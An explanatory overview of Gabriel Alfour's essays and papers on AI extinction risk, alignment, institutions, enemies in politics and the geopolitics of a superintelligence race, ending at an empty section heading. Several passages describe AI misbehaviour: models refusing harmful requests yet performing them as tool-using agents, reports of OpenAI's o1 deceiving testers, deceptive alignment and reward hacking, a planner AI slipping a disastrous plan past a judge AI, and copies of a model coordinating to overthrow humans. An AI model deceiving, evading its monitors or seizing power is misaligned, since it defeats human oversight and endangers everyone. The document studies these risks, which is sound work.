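# Cognition Café: Gabriel Alfour's essays on AI extinction risk and politics

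## Gabriel Alfour and the extinction argument behind the blog

Cognition Café is a Substack blog by Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture and campaigns against building machines more capable than humanity. In his essays on AI, he takes for granted the argument of *The Compendium* (2024), a long document for general readers by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues. *The Compendium* argues that companies are racing to build AI that nobody will be able to control, and that humanity must stop them to survive.

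Alfour came to AI from theoretical computer science, according to Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a podcast interview. Soon after university, he developed a programming language and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy. He expected AI to speed up technological progress, but after trying GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, he grew alarmed at where such systems were heading. He studied the subject and joined EleutherAI, an online community for open-source AI, where he met Connor Leahy. The two founded Conjecture in 2022. Alfour also advises ControlAI, a non-profit that says in *How You Can Help* that it wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

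Alfour told Clearer Thinking that he worried about technological acceleration in general before he worried about AI. Many others who worry about extinction started with AI.

Alfour had a Substack profile by March 2025, when Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), an interview with him and Leahy, linked to it. The blog had its own web address by that July. Reletter's *Cognition Café*, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists 32 issues, all free. It gives the blog's motto as "Surviving and Thriving in a Harsh Universe" and Alfour's description of himself as "Humanity is good, extinction is bad". Recent posts include "Rethinking Superintelligence", one about the left and right halves of the brain, and one about trying to do something "by frowning really hard".

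Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Leahy and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their summary describes AGI at one point as an intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and at another as a system that can do every task a human can do on a computer, which is all the extinction argument requires. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), in ControlAI's usage, is AI more capable than all of humanity combined. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity want, including when it is more capable than they are. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans.

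### From trained networks to superintelligence

Leahy and Alfour wrote the document with Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. The five start from the way developers make modern AI, which Leahy discussed under the slogan "AI is grown, not written" in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). Ordinary programmers write the rules that a program follows, but the developers of a language model write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, and then test the network to find out what it can do. This description of the engineering is undisputed. The conclusion that developers therefore don't understand their product is partly true, since researchers can explain some of a network's inner workings. The five anticipated this objection, arguing that a complete reading of one model would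 still leave a good deal about AI unexplained, just as a finished neuroscience would not explain how a company works.

Leahy and colleagues conclude from this that the observed trend is the only guide for forecasting, because humanity has no formal theory of intelligence. In 2024, AI was passing human benchmarks at an unprecedented pace, and the trend has continued since. But the lack of a theory should make everyone cautious, because nobody can show that AGI is impossible or that more chips and data lead all the way to it. Yet the five dismiss most of the debate over whether AGI is possible as pseudoscience, and then write that progress "is rapidly converging on building AGI".

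Alfour and his co-authors say that a few rich and ideologically driven people started the race to build AGI, that the big technology companies now fund it, and that governments will soon join. They attribute the race to a belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain extreme power. The funding is on record, but the motives are their interpretation, and at least one piece of evidence they gave for it was weak. They had quoted Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as saying that it avoids publishing work that would speed up AI, and had contrasted this with its release of Claude. A reader on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of the AI safety community argues, supplied the sentences that followed in the original. Anthropic had been talking about publishing research methods. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and deployed it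 after the gap to other public models had narrowed.

The same reader noticed a tension that matters for policy. The five wrote that the barrier to entry in AI is low and falling, but they also hold that resources, rather than insights, now limit progress. Both claims can be true only if the first is about reaching a given level of ability, which gets cheaper every year, and the second is about reaching the frontier, which gets more expensive. If the danger lies at the frontier, few organisations can create it, and a ban looks easier to enforce than the claim of low barriers suggests, at least for a while.

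The next step is from AGI to ASI. People do AI research on computers, so a system that can do all the work people do on computers can also do AI research and help build its successor. This nearly follows from the definition of AGI. The five also think that an ASI about as capable as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months. That is a judgement about speed, and their own premise counts somewhat against it. If chips and electricity are the bottleneck, a million artificial researchers will have to share the same chips, though they might find ways to need fewer. One reader thought a sudden jump was possible but was very unsure, which seems about right given what the 2024 text offers.

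### Whether anyone could control it

The central claim is that people would be powerless against such a system. Leahy and colleagues compare this to the Holocene extinction, in which humans have wiped out other species, mostly without malice, while reshaping the world for their own ends. The term used for this in the 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk was "intelligence domination".

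The five also use chess as an analogy, writing that a player rated 1200 has one-in-a-million odds against a grandmaster rated 2500 and essentially none against a program rated 3600. The standard rating formula actually gives the weaker player about one point in every 1,800 games against the grandmaster and one in a million against the program, so the player is still almost certain to lose to either. A critic on LessWrong answered that chess is perfectly predictable and the world is chaotic, so even an enormous intelligence would run into limits on what it can foresee. That is true, but the people opposing it would face limits too, and it only has to foresee better than they do.

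The same critic also raised stronger objections. A small man can drive a huge truck because the truck has a cockpit, the critic wrote, and nothing shows that a powerful AI must lack one. Generals command force that no civilian can match, yet most countries do not suffer constant coups. Someone replied that American generals cannot stage a coup because their subordinates would report them. By the same reasoning, a billion copies of a future model would have to coordinate in secret before they could overthrow anyone. But coordination should be easier for them than for soldiers in an army, because copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers set by training) and probably much the same values. Another commenter added that once AI does the work and the fighting, whoever controls it will not need the cooperation of ordinary people, and that need is a large part of what restrains human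 rulers.

The extinction analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. As humans grew more capable, they set up nature reserves, and some now try to bring back the mammoth. That is some comfort, although these efforts began only after the mammoth had died out.

All of these exchanges come down to whether an AI's aims would differ from ours. Superior power makes an AI dangerous if they do, and the comparison with other species assumes that they will. Several readers complained that the text never quite argues for this assumption. The chapter on catastrophe ends with the question of why a godlike AI would not follow human goals, and the next chapter explains why alignment is difficult. But the text doesn't give a reason to expect that a system with *slightly* wrong values, as current chatbots seem to have, would become indifferent to human survival as it grew stronger. The authors conceded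 that several people, technical readers much more often than others, had told them the extinction part lacked detail, and said they were working on it.

### Whether alignment research can catch up

The argument therefore depends on alignment. Leahy and colleagues think alignment needs Nobel Prize-quality breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, in fields that resist scientific understanding, and they suspect there is not enough time. They are unimpressed by current methods. They call training a model out of bad behaviour whack-a-mole, because the model learns to stop showing the behaviour while the cause may remain. Nor do they think handing the research to AI solves the problem, because humans must still check the results, like preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins.

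Some evidence from 2024 supported the first complaint. A commenter who had co-written one of three papers on the question reported that the refusals companies train into chatbots carried over poorly to agents, meaning models that act through tools. A model would decline to explain how to do something harmful, then do it when it had the means. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had refused in 85% of cases, which suggested that weaker models had failed to see the consequences of their actions. The first commenter agreed that smarter models did better but still found the gap worrying. These models are two years old, and the result is better evidence of how training generalised then than of any fixed limit.

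The preschooler analogy is purely a matter of judgement. One reader instead compared the situation to smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones, who have to reveal all their unfinished thinking and whom the reviewers can test in extreme situations. Which comparison fits depends on how large the jump in ability is, and therefore on how fast the step from AGI to ASI happens.

Alfour believes the world needs to prevent the development of superintelligence for at least the next two decades, according to Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse in *Gabe Alfour on why AI alignment is hard*, an episode of her podcast Consistently Candid. He had explained why he thought alignment was hard in December 2022, in a written debate with a researcher from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He argued that ideas such as "intelligence" and "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's readiness to accept correction)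 are too big to study whole, and that people are bad at breaking abstract ideas into testable parts when they have few measurements to guide them, as in psychology, sociology and philosophy. Researchers therefore get poor feedback on whether they are making progress.

He also worried about sudden qualitative changes. A model might behave well in the laboratory but, once deployed, start storing its knowledge somewhere new, such as in notes on the internet. Tools that read the model's weights would then miss that knowledge.

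His opponent thought researchers could get better feedback than that. He argued that they can safely reproduce reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success, before it becomes a danger. He thought there was more than a 50% chance that they could also study deceptive alignment in advance, where a model behaves well only until it can get away with stopping. He added that if models often change how they store information, researchers will have plenty of cases to study, and he asked why a change that happens only once should come just as the model becomes dangerous. Alfour replied that he expected such a change to cause the catastrophe.

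They then discussed a scheme in which one AI proposes plans and another, trained on the same data, helps humans judge them. Alfour feared that the planner would acquire some new ability and get a disastrous plan past the judge. His opponent kept asking why the judge would not acquire it too, and none of Alfour's scenarios satisfied him. Alfour did better with another argument, which his opponent accepted in principle. A model with even a pencil and paper can think in ways that the model alone cannot, so the combination might disempower everyone even if nothing inside the model represents such a plan. In that case, making each model safe would not solve the whole problem.

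If feedback is poor and institutions are slow, the wait has to be long, but the figure of twenty years is Alfour's judgement and doesn't follow from the argument.

In 2023 Conjecture proposed a technical answer called "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI from parts that reason in human-like steps, so that people could know in advance what a system could and could not do. No leading developer adopted it. Leahy and Alfour still wanted predictable limits in 2025, when they discussed "boundedness" with Machine Learning Street Talk as a level of safety beside alignment and corrigibility, along with the shortcomings of current attempts to achieve it.

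Opinion about alignment has shifted a good deal since *The Compendium* came out. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Quintin Pope, another researcher, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved".

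Others think the comfort is premature, for a reason similar to the preschooler example. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing a system less capable than a human should not be very hard, because a person can read what it did and see whether it was bad. When the system is smarter than its overseers, they have no ground truth to check against. Good behaviour in today's models is evidence about those models, but the two camps disagree about how far that evidence extends beyond them. The five cannot settle that disagreement by pointing to the state of research in 2024.

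Specialists are still worried too. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Disempowerment is broader than extinction, and people who attend such a summit are presumably more worried than most. The authors' complaint about money, at least, still holds. By one estimate, the world's spending on AI safety is less than 1% of what investors put into the frontier companies each year, and the ratio is 1 to 500 if the cost of building data centres is included.

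### What to do about it, and how readers took it

If alignment will not arrive in time, the race has to stop. Leahy and colleagues call for global governance mature enough to develop technology "conscientiously and justly". They reject what they call the reactive framework, in which companies name dangerous capabilities and respond when a model shows them. They argue that other hazardous industries have to show safety first, and that people will dispute any warning sign when it appears. A reader objected that company policies such as Anthropic's define the thresholds and safeguards before the capability exists, so the companies are not simply waiting for harm. The same reader agreed that the lack of a roadmap for governments to enforce these policies was bad.

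The document advises citizens to talk about the risk, coordinate and use the ordinary channels of politics. Some readers were disappointed. One wrote that it calls extinction the most important issue in the world and nearly everyone else's approach wrong, then tells people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. One of the five authors replied that they had cut a final section on how the pieces add up. The author said that talking and civic work are not a full plan, and pointed to *A Narrow Path*, a separate set of policy proposals, for one. But the author argued that every good plan needs the public to know about the danger, so that is where to begin. ControlAI now works on the same lack of awareness through its Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process.

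The factual corrections were numerous and mostly small:

- **Electricity.** The authors had put the consumption of data centres that train AI at up to that of 1,000 American households in a year. A reader worked out that a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as 121,000 households. Even the energy for one training run, that of Meta's Llama 3 405B, came to the yearly use of about 3,800. The authors promised to check the sums.
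- **Falling costs.** They had contrasted the $43,000 it took to train GPT-2 in 2019 with $20 in 2024. The first figure belonged to the full model and the second to a version less than a tenth of its size. Like for like, the later cost was about $250, so the price had fallen by a factor of roughly 170 and not 2,000. They accepted this.
- **Clusters.** They had announced the first cluster of 100,000 chips for later in 2024, when xAI already had one running.
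- **Units.** On the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the one comment questioned a footnote about the cost of training "per 1m tokens", a figure that depends on the size of the model and the efficiency of the chips.

The electricity error made the authors' case look weaker than it was, so it was carelessness more than slant. The trends they needed hold despite all four. A complaint about OpenAI's o1 model was more serious. The authors had presented people who doubted reports that the model was deceptive as explaining away a danger. A reader said the doubters had a specific reason, because the tests measured capability and the testers had induced the deception. The authors said they would reread the literature and probably change the wording.

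They conceded less on tone. The prologue includes the line "If you do nothing, evil triumphs, and that's it." One commenter warned that this makes AI developers sound deliberately wicked, which seemed false and might lead people to stop reading. An author replied that they had deliberately made the prologue adversarial, unlike the rest of the document, and would wait to see whether it put people off. The commenter also suggested changing "hateful" to "indifferent" in the phrase "machines of hateful competition". That was fair, since the argument is that AI needs no malice to kill people. Another reader wanted the introduction to admit early how crazy the claim sounds to a layperson. An author answered that such hedging makes writers sound more uncertain and defensive than they are.

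The harshest critic thought none of this would matter, arguing that the public ignores alignment because the arguments do not convince, and that a nicer format will not help. Many people did take notice in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, posted a resignation letter. Millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. The insiders' estimates seem to have frightened them more than any argument about how the catastrophe would happen.

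## Essays on enemies, institutions and coordination between states

*The Compendium* asks its readers to use ordinary political channels. Much of Alfour's other work is about why those channels work badly and how to deal with opponents in the meantime. He set out his general view of institutions in July 2025 on Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking, where Greenberg questioned him at length about institutions before they discussed AI agents.

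### Institutions that have not kept up

Alfour's worry began with technology in general, so he sees AI mostly as speeding technology up, though autonomous agents add a further danger. He likes to draw a graph of the blast radius of the biggest bomb that anyone can build for under a million dollars. Eventually the radius covers the whole Earth, and from then on civilisation depends on institutions that stop anyone from setting the bomb off. The bomb is a metaphor that also applies to engineered viruses.

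Alfour judges institutions by how people would react if somebody found a way to make a nuclear bomb for a thousand dollars. In a well-run world they would be excited and start planning to reshape the climate, while in ours they would be terrified. This test is extremely demanding, because it takes only one person among eight billion who wants to use the bomb, and none of the reforms he went on to suggest would reliably stop that person.

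Alfour called the design of such institutions "above my pay grade" and described their properties instead. People would welcome disagreement between experts as a sign that they had something to learn. A country would test a change to its minimum wage in one city or state before adopting it. There would be an anarcho-capitalist city and a communist one. A president could regularly poll every PhD in a field, or every citizen. Alfour said that Western constitutions are some 250 years old and still designed for people who travel by horse. Greenberg answered that the United States might do better to follow its constitution more closely, and doubted that anyone today could write a better one. Alfour agreed that it was not obvious anyone could, but thought people lacked the ambition more than the intelligence or the science. The late eighteenth century had a movement devoted to building institutions,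 he said, while even today's progress movement concentrates mostly on technology and growth.

He thinks institutions, like companies and families, decay because order takes effort to maintain, and that big ones decay faster. One remedy would be to give every law and institution an expiry date, so that somebody has to put effort into renewing it. Another is to pay for maintenance, which he thinks Western societies find unglamorous. But each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to kill a good law, a drawback he did not discuss, although he complained about lobbyists in the same conversation.

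Social media was his main example of a failure to govern. States regulated newspapers, radio and television closely but "gave up" when social media arrived. Companies now profit from outrage, and hostile governments can buy advertisements. Greenberg pointed out that nobody agrees on how far foreign propaganda changes minds. Alfour cited examples such as pro-Hamas material on TikTok, some of which he would bet came from Hamas itself, but he had no measurements. His proposal was stronger than this evidence. Duties would grow with audience size. Group chats of under 100 people would have very strong privacy, accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers would be largely free, and anyone with more than a million would face much stricter rules on false news and attacks on private individuals. Judges would apply the rules, not a ministry of truth. He regards any such rule as a first draft, to be tried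 in different places and replaced when it fails.

He makes the same argument against aligning AI with a list of principles. He said anyone who thinks they know the right principles should write them down as a constitution and ask whether they would trust a world government that followed it without revision. Greenberg objected that AI companies revise their models constantly. Alfour accepted that slow growth under an international agreement could work, but said the companies are racing to automate their own research, which would end the revisions. The comparison with a world government therefore depends on the forecast of a sudden jump in AI ability. Alfour added that many people in AI safety are naive about the companies' lobbying and publicity, and do not see that they are in an adversarial game.

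### Greenpeace as a practice enemy

In *How to think about enemies: the example of Greenpeace*, Alfour tries to teach people to see such games. He tells "nice smart people" who want nuclear power, carbon markets and carbon capture to help with climate change that Greenpeace is their enemy, though he does not mean that it is evil. He defines enemies as two sides that have lasting opposed interests, do not expect reconciliation or a lasting compromise soon, and are both players in politics, which he calls "The Game". Each side can then be expected to work against the other.

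Alfour thinks people usually make one of two mistakes about enemies. Nice people notice that Greenpeace's supporters are nice too, conclude that they can't be enemies, and lose to them. Mean people become tribal, organise their whole politics around the opponent, and start denying climate change because Greenpeace believes in it.

His main evidence is a letter that Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations sent to Congress in 2019. The signatories promised to "vigorously oppose" any legislation that promoted what they called corporate schemes, and they listed emissions trading, offsets, carbon capture and nuclear power among these. He moves from this to a much larger claim, that environmentally minded people trust Greenpeace and purposely slow nuclear energy down when they go to work for environmental regulators. The only source he cites for this is a BBC article on a bat barrier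 that added about £100 million to the cost of a British railway, and he doesn't connect Greenpeace to the barrier.

Alfour uses chess as a toy model of enmity, since a good move for one player is a bad move for the other. By the same logic, every dollar that Greenpeace receives is, to a first approximation, a loss for its opponents. Greenpeace International alone gets about a hundred million dollars a year from its national and regional branches. Any public trust or access to policymakers that Greenpeace gains is also a loss for its opponents.

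Alfour wants people to fight their enemies within three sets of rules. The first is the law, with rare exceptions such as the armed resistance to the Nazis. The second is the social facts about what attracts attention, such as that a striking picture attracts more of it than a long essay. The third is one's own morals, which forbid lying even when it would help. He is scathing about people who agree in principle that some enemies need opposing but find a moral objection to every plan for doing so. He also dismisses the worry about becoming too aggressive, because he thinks his readers are not nearly aggressive enough. That may be true of the readers he has in mind, but other people can read the essay too.

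In the last part of the essay, Alfour argues that strength makes cooperation possible. Someone who never fights back gets exploited and has nothing to bargain with. Once each side can hurt the other, both gain from restraint, and they can negotiate or even join forces against a greater danger. He adds that enemies are rarely opposed on everything. He credits Greenpeace, for example, with raising awareness of climate change, and wishes there were similar groups for the problems he cares about, such as low fertility and rising rents.

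By this point the chess model no longer fits. Alfour calls it a first approximation, but his closing advice depends on the model being wrong. Suppose a Greenpeace campaign does a supporter of nuclear power one unit of good by drawing attention to the climate and three units of harm by blocking reactors. The supporter loses two units overall and would rather the campaign did not happen, so the remark about every dollar still holds. But both sides could prefer a deal in which Greenpeace kept up the climate work and spent less on fighting reactors. Chess has no such deals, because whatever one player gains the other loses. Deterrence doesn't fit chess either, because it works only when both sides want to avoid some outcome.

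### What the LessWrong readers disputed

The first person to reply asked whether anyone knew *why* Greenpeace opposed some market solutions. In five minutes of searching, they had found one reason, which was that a rich country might pay the dictator of a poor one a billion dollars to wreck the poor country's environment. Alfour couldn't tell whether this was a joke. He wrote that if it was serious, it missed the point, because an enemy can have arguments, which is correct under his definition.

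Another reader made a stronger version of the complaint, arguing that movements tend to lose when they pick enemies by their policies without studying their reasons. The reader said that Greenpeace would most like its opponents to be rich technologists who brush aside worries about the exploitation of poor countries, and that Alfour was doing "an excellent job blending in with them". Alfour said the reader was projecting and called the problem much smaller than the failure to organise. He then offered to read a longer write-up, and the two parted on good terms. The reader had the better argument. Alfour's definition doesn't require knowing an opponent's reasons, but his advice on negotiating does, because a negotiator has to know what the other side might accept.

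In his defence, Alfour said he had already written an essay against tech-libertarianism. It is addressed to economists, techno-optimists and libertarians, and warns that concentrated wealth leads to abuses of power. In the comments he explained that people with more money have more ways to invest it, and that past some point capital earns more than work does. He also maintained that rule by the rich is bad for liberty and democracy. One reader answered that Alfour had assumed an ideal of equality which his audience doesn't share, and had offered no data on wealth and freedom. Alfour had used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of the harm billionaires do, but the reader thought that the company's internal files, published after the sale, revealed a worse threat from the state, and that private wealth helps to check the state. Alfour's reply about returns on capital explains why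 fortunes grow, but it doesn't show that their growth reduces freedom.

The longest argument over Greenpeace was about evidence. A reader held that anyone whose writing is likely to make people think worse of a real organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. Alfour had cited one letter, mostly about fossil fuels, which hundreds of groups had signed. The reader said the letter might have been a compromise, and that even Wikipedia's introduction would have better supported the claim that Greenpeace opposes nuclear power. Alfour called this "a selective demand for rigour" and said such demands make people systematically too positive about others. He listed five statements, among them that a pro-nuclear reader loses whenever Greenpeace gets a dollar, and asked which needed more support. The reader said that nearly every group that argues about politics is too careless in criticising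 outsiders, but Alfour thought this ignored the obvious evidence.

The reader was too hard on the letter, since a group that signs a promise to fight nuclear legislation has taken a position. But the letter can't support the claims about regulators, or the claim that Greenpeace does more harm than good, which the remark about every dollar depends on. Alfour also didn't show that a demand for sources protects enemies. As the reader said, the demand is for better criticism, not milder criticism, and Alfour could have met it in a few minutes in this case.

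Alfour thought the norm had done real damage, because the LessWrong community had "supported three orgs racing to AGI", meaning DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader thought most people there regarded the companies' work as a disaster, and linked to an old discussion of OpenAI to show that opinion was mixed. Alfour read the top replies. The most popular one ended with a suggestion that people who cared about safety should consider working at OpenAI. The next commenter was pleased that OpenAI funded researchers such as Paul Christiano, whose work on training models with human feedback later helped to produce ChatGPT. The reader pointed out that the same commenter had also worried that OpenAI was shortening the time left before AGI. Alfour said that by support he meant actions, not feelings, and gave other examples, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky introducing DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to the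 investor Peter Thiel.

Alfour showed that influential members of the community had helped the companies while fearing what they might build, but not that the community had a common policy or that its hostility would have slowed anyone down. The argument that hostility would have helped rests on a prediction that people who saw OpenAI as an enemy would have expected it to use all its research, including the part labelled safety, to make its models more capable. That expectation looks sound in hindsight, at least for research on human feedback.

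Finally, a reader objected that "enemy" implies a wish to harm, and suggested that "opponent" would do for chess and for most policy disputes. Alfour replied that political opposition lasts much longer than a chess game, and that AI companies will be enemies until they build ASI or something durably prevents them from doing so. He conceded that lasting opposition involves hostility in practice and makes it hard to stay cordial. Elsewhere in the thread, he had advised people to be quicker to consider others enemies and to remain cordial with them, though he admitted that his own replies were abrasive.

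### A race with three endings

Alfour's papers on geopolitics, written with Alex Amadori, Eva Behrens and Andrea Miotti, rest on the same idea, that a party needs strength before it can bargain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, September 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect superintelligence to do. Believers in "dominance" think the first country to build it will control it and be able to disarm everyone else easily. Believers in "extinction" expect the same speed and power but think humans will lose control. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work without making anyone all-powerful or killing everyone.

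*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which the four posted to the Social Science Research Network in December 2025, models what governments would do if the fast forecasts are right and no international agreement stops them. Once AI can do the main work of AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. Its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome every rival. Superpowers see this coming and race. One of them may win and dominate the world permanently, or it may lose control of its AI systems, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A superpower that is falling behind may also realise that it has one last chance and attack the leader's AI programme, starting a major war. Such an attack is more likely if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide its progress.

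The claim that the lead can only grow needs more support. If two countries move along the same curve, the one that is six months behind stays six months behind, though those six months represent a larger difference in ability as the curve steepens. Theft or copying would shorten the delay, and only an extra advantage, such as more chips or sabotage, would lengthen it. The model therefore depends on whether a short delay is enough to disarm a nuclear power. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives reasons to doubt that it is: militaries adapt to one another under pressure, which leaves few easy victories even for a perfect intelligence, and first-mover advantages are smaller than they look.

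Analysts also disagree about how likely war is and which side would start it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that threatened states will use cyberattacks, or even missiles, against a rival's data centres. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They think a state protecting a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely to start one than a state trying to prevent such a monopoly. Alfour and his co-authors, by contrast, expect the state that is behind to attack.

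Middle powers (countries such as Germany or Canada that cannot compete in the race) do badly in every scenario. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold equipment that AI companies need, but the superpowers could build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be hard to believe because it would be vague and all-or-nothing. The remaining option is "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower. The wager succeeds only if the superpower gets to ASI first, avoids a war, keeps control of the ASI and then chooses to respect a country that can no longer resist. Even if each step had a 70% chance, the wager would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

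*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives no detailed forecast for the case where AI stops improving before it can automate research. It lists some dangers of that case, including weapons that break nuclear deterrence, extreme concentration of power through automation, and mass manipulation, to which democracies are especially vulnerable.

Even selfish superpowers will not necessarily race to build ASI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that under certain conditions a moratorium on ASI is in a state's own interest. The same authors' next paper is an attempt to create those conditions from outside.

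### A coalition of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that countries could begin without the United States or China. Alfour and his co-authors intend it to push other states into a system of inspections and limits such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants the two superpowers to lead, while the treaty is a way to start if they won't.

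The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so no member would have to antagonise a superpower before then. By a rough calculation, the European Union and India together would meet both thresholds. Once the treaty was in force, members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the inspection system went beyond an agreed limit in AI research, all members would respond together, starting with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the coalition would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence.

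The authors hope that the coalition will attract members as it grows, because each country that joins makes staying out worse for the rest. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so both would hurry to cooperate instead of racing each other.

The plan's escalating penalties partly fix a problem that the earlier paper found in nuclear threats, which leave no step between doing nothing and catastrophe. The problem remains for the most severe penalty, an attack on a superpower's data centres. Such an attack risks the major war that the earlier paper lists among its three disasters, and the threat is believable only if middle powers would accept that risk.

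Anton Leicht makes the strongest objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop the superpowers from outside, and regards that honesty as proof that it can't be done. He argues that the plan offers no way to back out, that it asks very different governments to act as one, and that members would gain a lot by deserting. The plan could also do harm just by becoming well known. Middle-power governments would see a movement that wanted them to spend scarce influence on a global mission, and Americans would see foreigners trying to regulate their economy behind their backs. Leicht would rather have safety advocates help these countries resist misuse of AI and economic decline.

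The point about desertion is the hardest to answer. All countries share the benefit of preventing ASI, but only members pay for the sanctions. A small country that leaves keeps most of the benefit and gets better terms from Washington. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts* describes the same problem in trade, where the United States can press countries such as Japan and Canada separately, and where adding members also adds conflicting interests.

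A LessWrong reader made a similar argument, adding that governments which expected ASI within two to five years would absorb enormous economic costs for a chance at decisive advantage. Amadori replied that this was why the plan includes self-defence, and that it would be surprising if the coalition formed so fast that it never needed any of its penalties. On desertion, Amadori admitted that there had not been time to address it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Those penalties also need members willing to impose them, so they raise the same problem. Amadori's better answer was that leaders would be hard to bribe if they believed that even the best outcome of a race would effectively end their own state. That holds for a country whose departure would end the coalition, but one that expects the rest to carry on without it can share the fear and still take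 the bribe. Another reader thought that governments which feared for their sovereignty more than for human survival would probably build weapons of mass destruction instead.

Other proposals ask less of middle powers. Forethought, a research group, suggests that they keep their leverage through factories, semiconductors and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, and use it to make sure that an American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises them to keep valuable partnerships and build up enough choice and bargaining power to avoid subordination. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a report that recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, spreading development over perhaps a decade. The first two plans would not stop the AI race, and the third needs the superpowers' consent, which Alfour and his co-authors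 were trying to do without.

The coalition needs governments that already fear superintelligence enough to pay for stopping it, and few seem to. When someone remarked that most Canadians aren't thinking about the subject, Amadori answered that awareness campaigns could change that, because most people don't know that companies are trying to build superintelligence and wouldn't like it if they knew.

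## The debate with davidad over whether language models have learned what is good

Alfour's treaty makes sense only if superintelligence would probably be deadly. David Dalrymple, the researcher who cut his estimate of extinction risk so sharply in January 2026, has largely stopped believing that. He writes as davidad. After a post on X set off the argument, Alfour and davidad debated the matter in writing and published the unedited result on LessWrong on 26 January 2026, as *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*

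A natural abstraction is a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because it matches a pattern in the world. "Tree" is a plausible example. Anyone who knows that an object is a tree can predict roots, bark and growth, so a child, a botanist and an image classifier end up with much the same category. davidad, who took the phrase from John Wentworth, thinks goodness is such a concept and that any capable enough learner would find it. Alfour thinks people use the word "good" for many different things.

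### What davidad thinks changed

davidad claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best language models went through a "phase transition". They "grokked" goodness, meaning that they grasped the idea itself, where earlier models had merely mirrored human values.

He weighs this against two things he used to believe. From 1999 to 2012 he thought a mind that was superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. From 2016 to 2023 he thought a mind could have superhuman abilities without being moral, because of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and has no morals. He finds recent models "vastly more likely" on the older belief. He now holds a compromise view that strategic skill can exist without morality, but that the most efficient way to build it involves learning basically all human concepts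 and making them more coherent. A system built this way learns goodness along with the rest, so he thinks alignment is much easier than he had thought.

The evidence does less to distinguish between the two beliefs than he suggests. A program trained on human writing would learn to talk about morality as people do whichever belief is true, since the AlphaZero view says only that a program *can* be skilled without being moral. The evidence gives the older belief much support only if the models have gone beyond what people taught them, which Alfour denies.

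Alfour believes neither humans nor machines have discovered what goodness is. He thinks people reason well about morals only in narrow domains close to everyday experience. In his view, someone who had discovered goodness could say which constitutions are strictly better, what an all-powerful being should do, and how to handle abortion, embryo selection and extreme concentrations of power.

davidad, who claims only a partial grasp himself, tried two of these. He gave abortion almost no moral weight in the first weeks and extreme weight once the fetus could survive independently, though he thought legal restrictions tend not to produce the desired outcomes. On embryo selection, he approved of voluntary changes that widen the gene pool and condemned coercion and anything that shrinks it. Alfour replied that the first weeks do matter to many people, that most babies would not survive without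 their parents either, and that what counts as a wider gene pool depends on how one measures it. They left both matters there.

### Alfour's two questions

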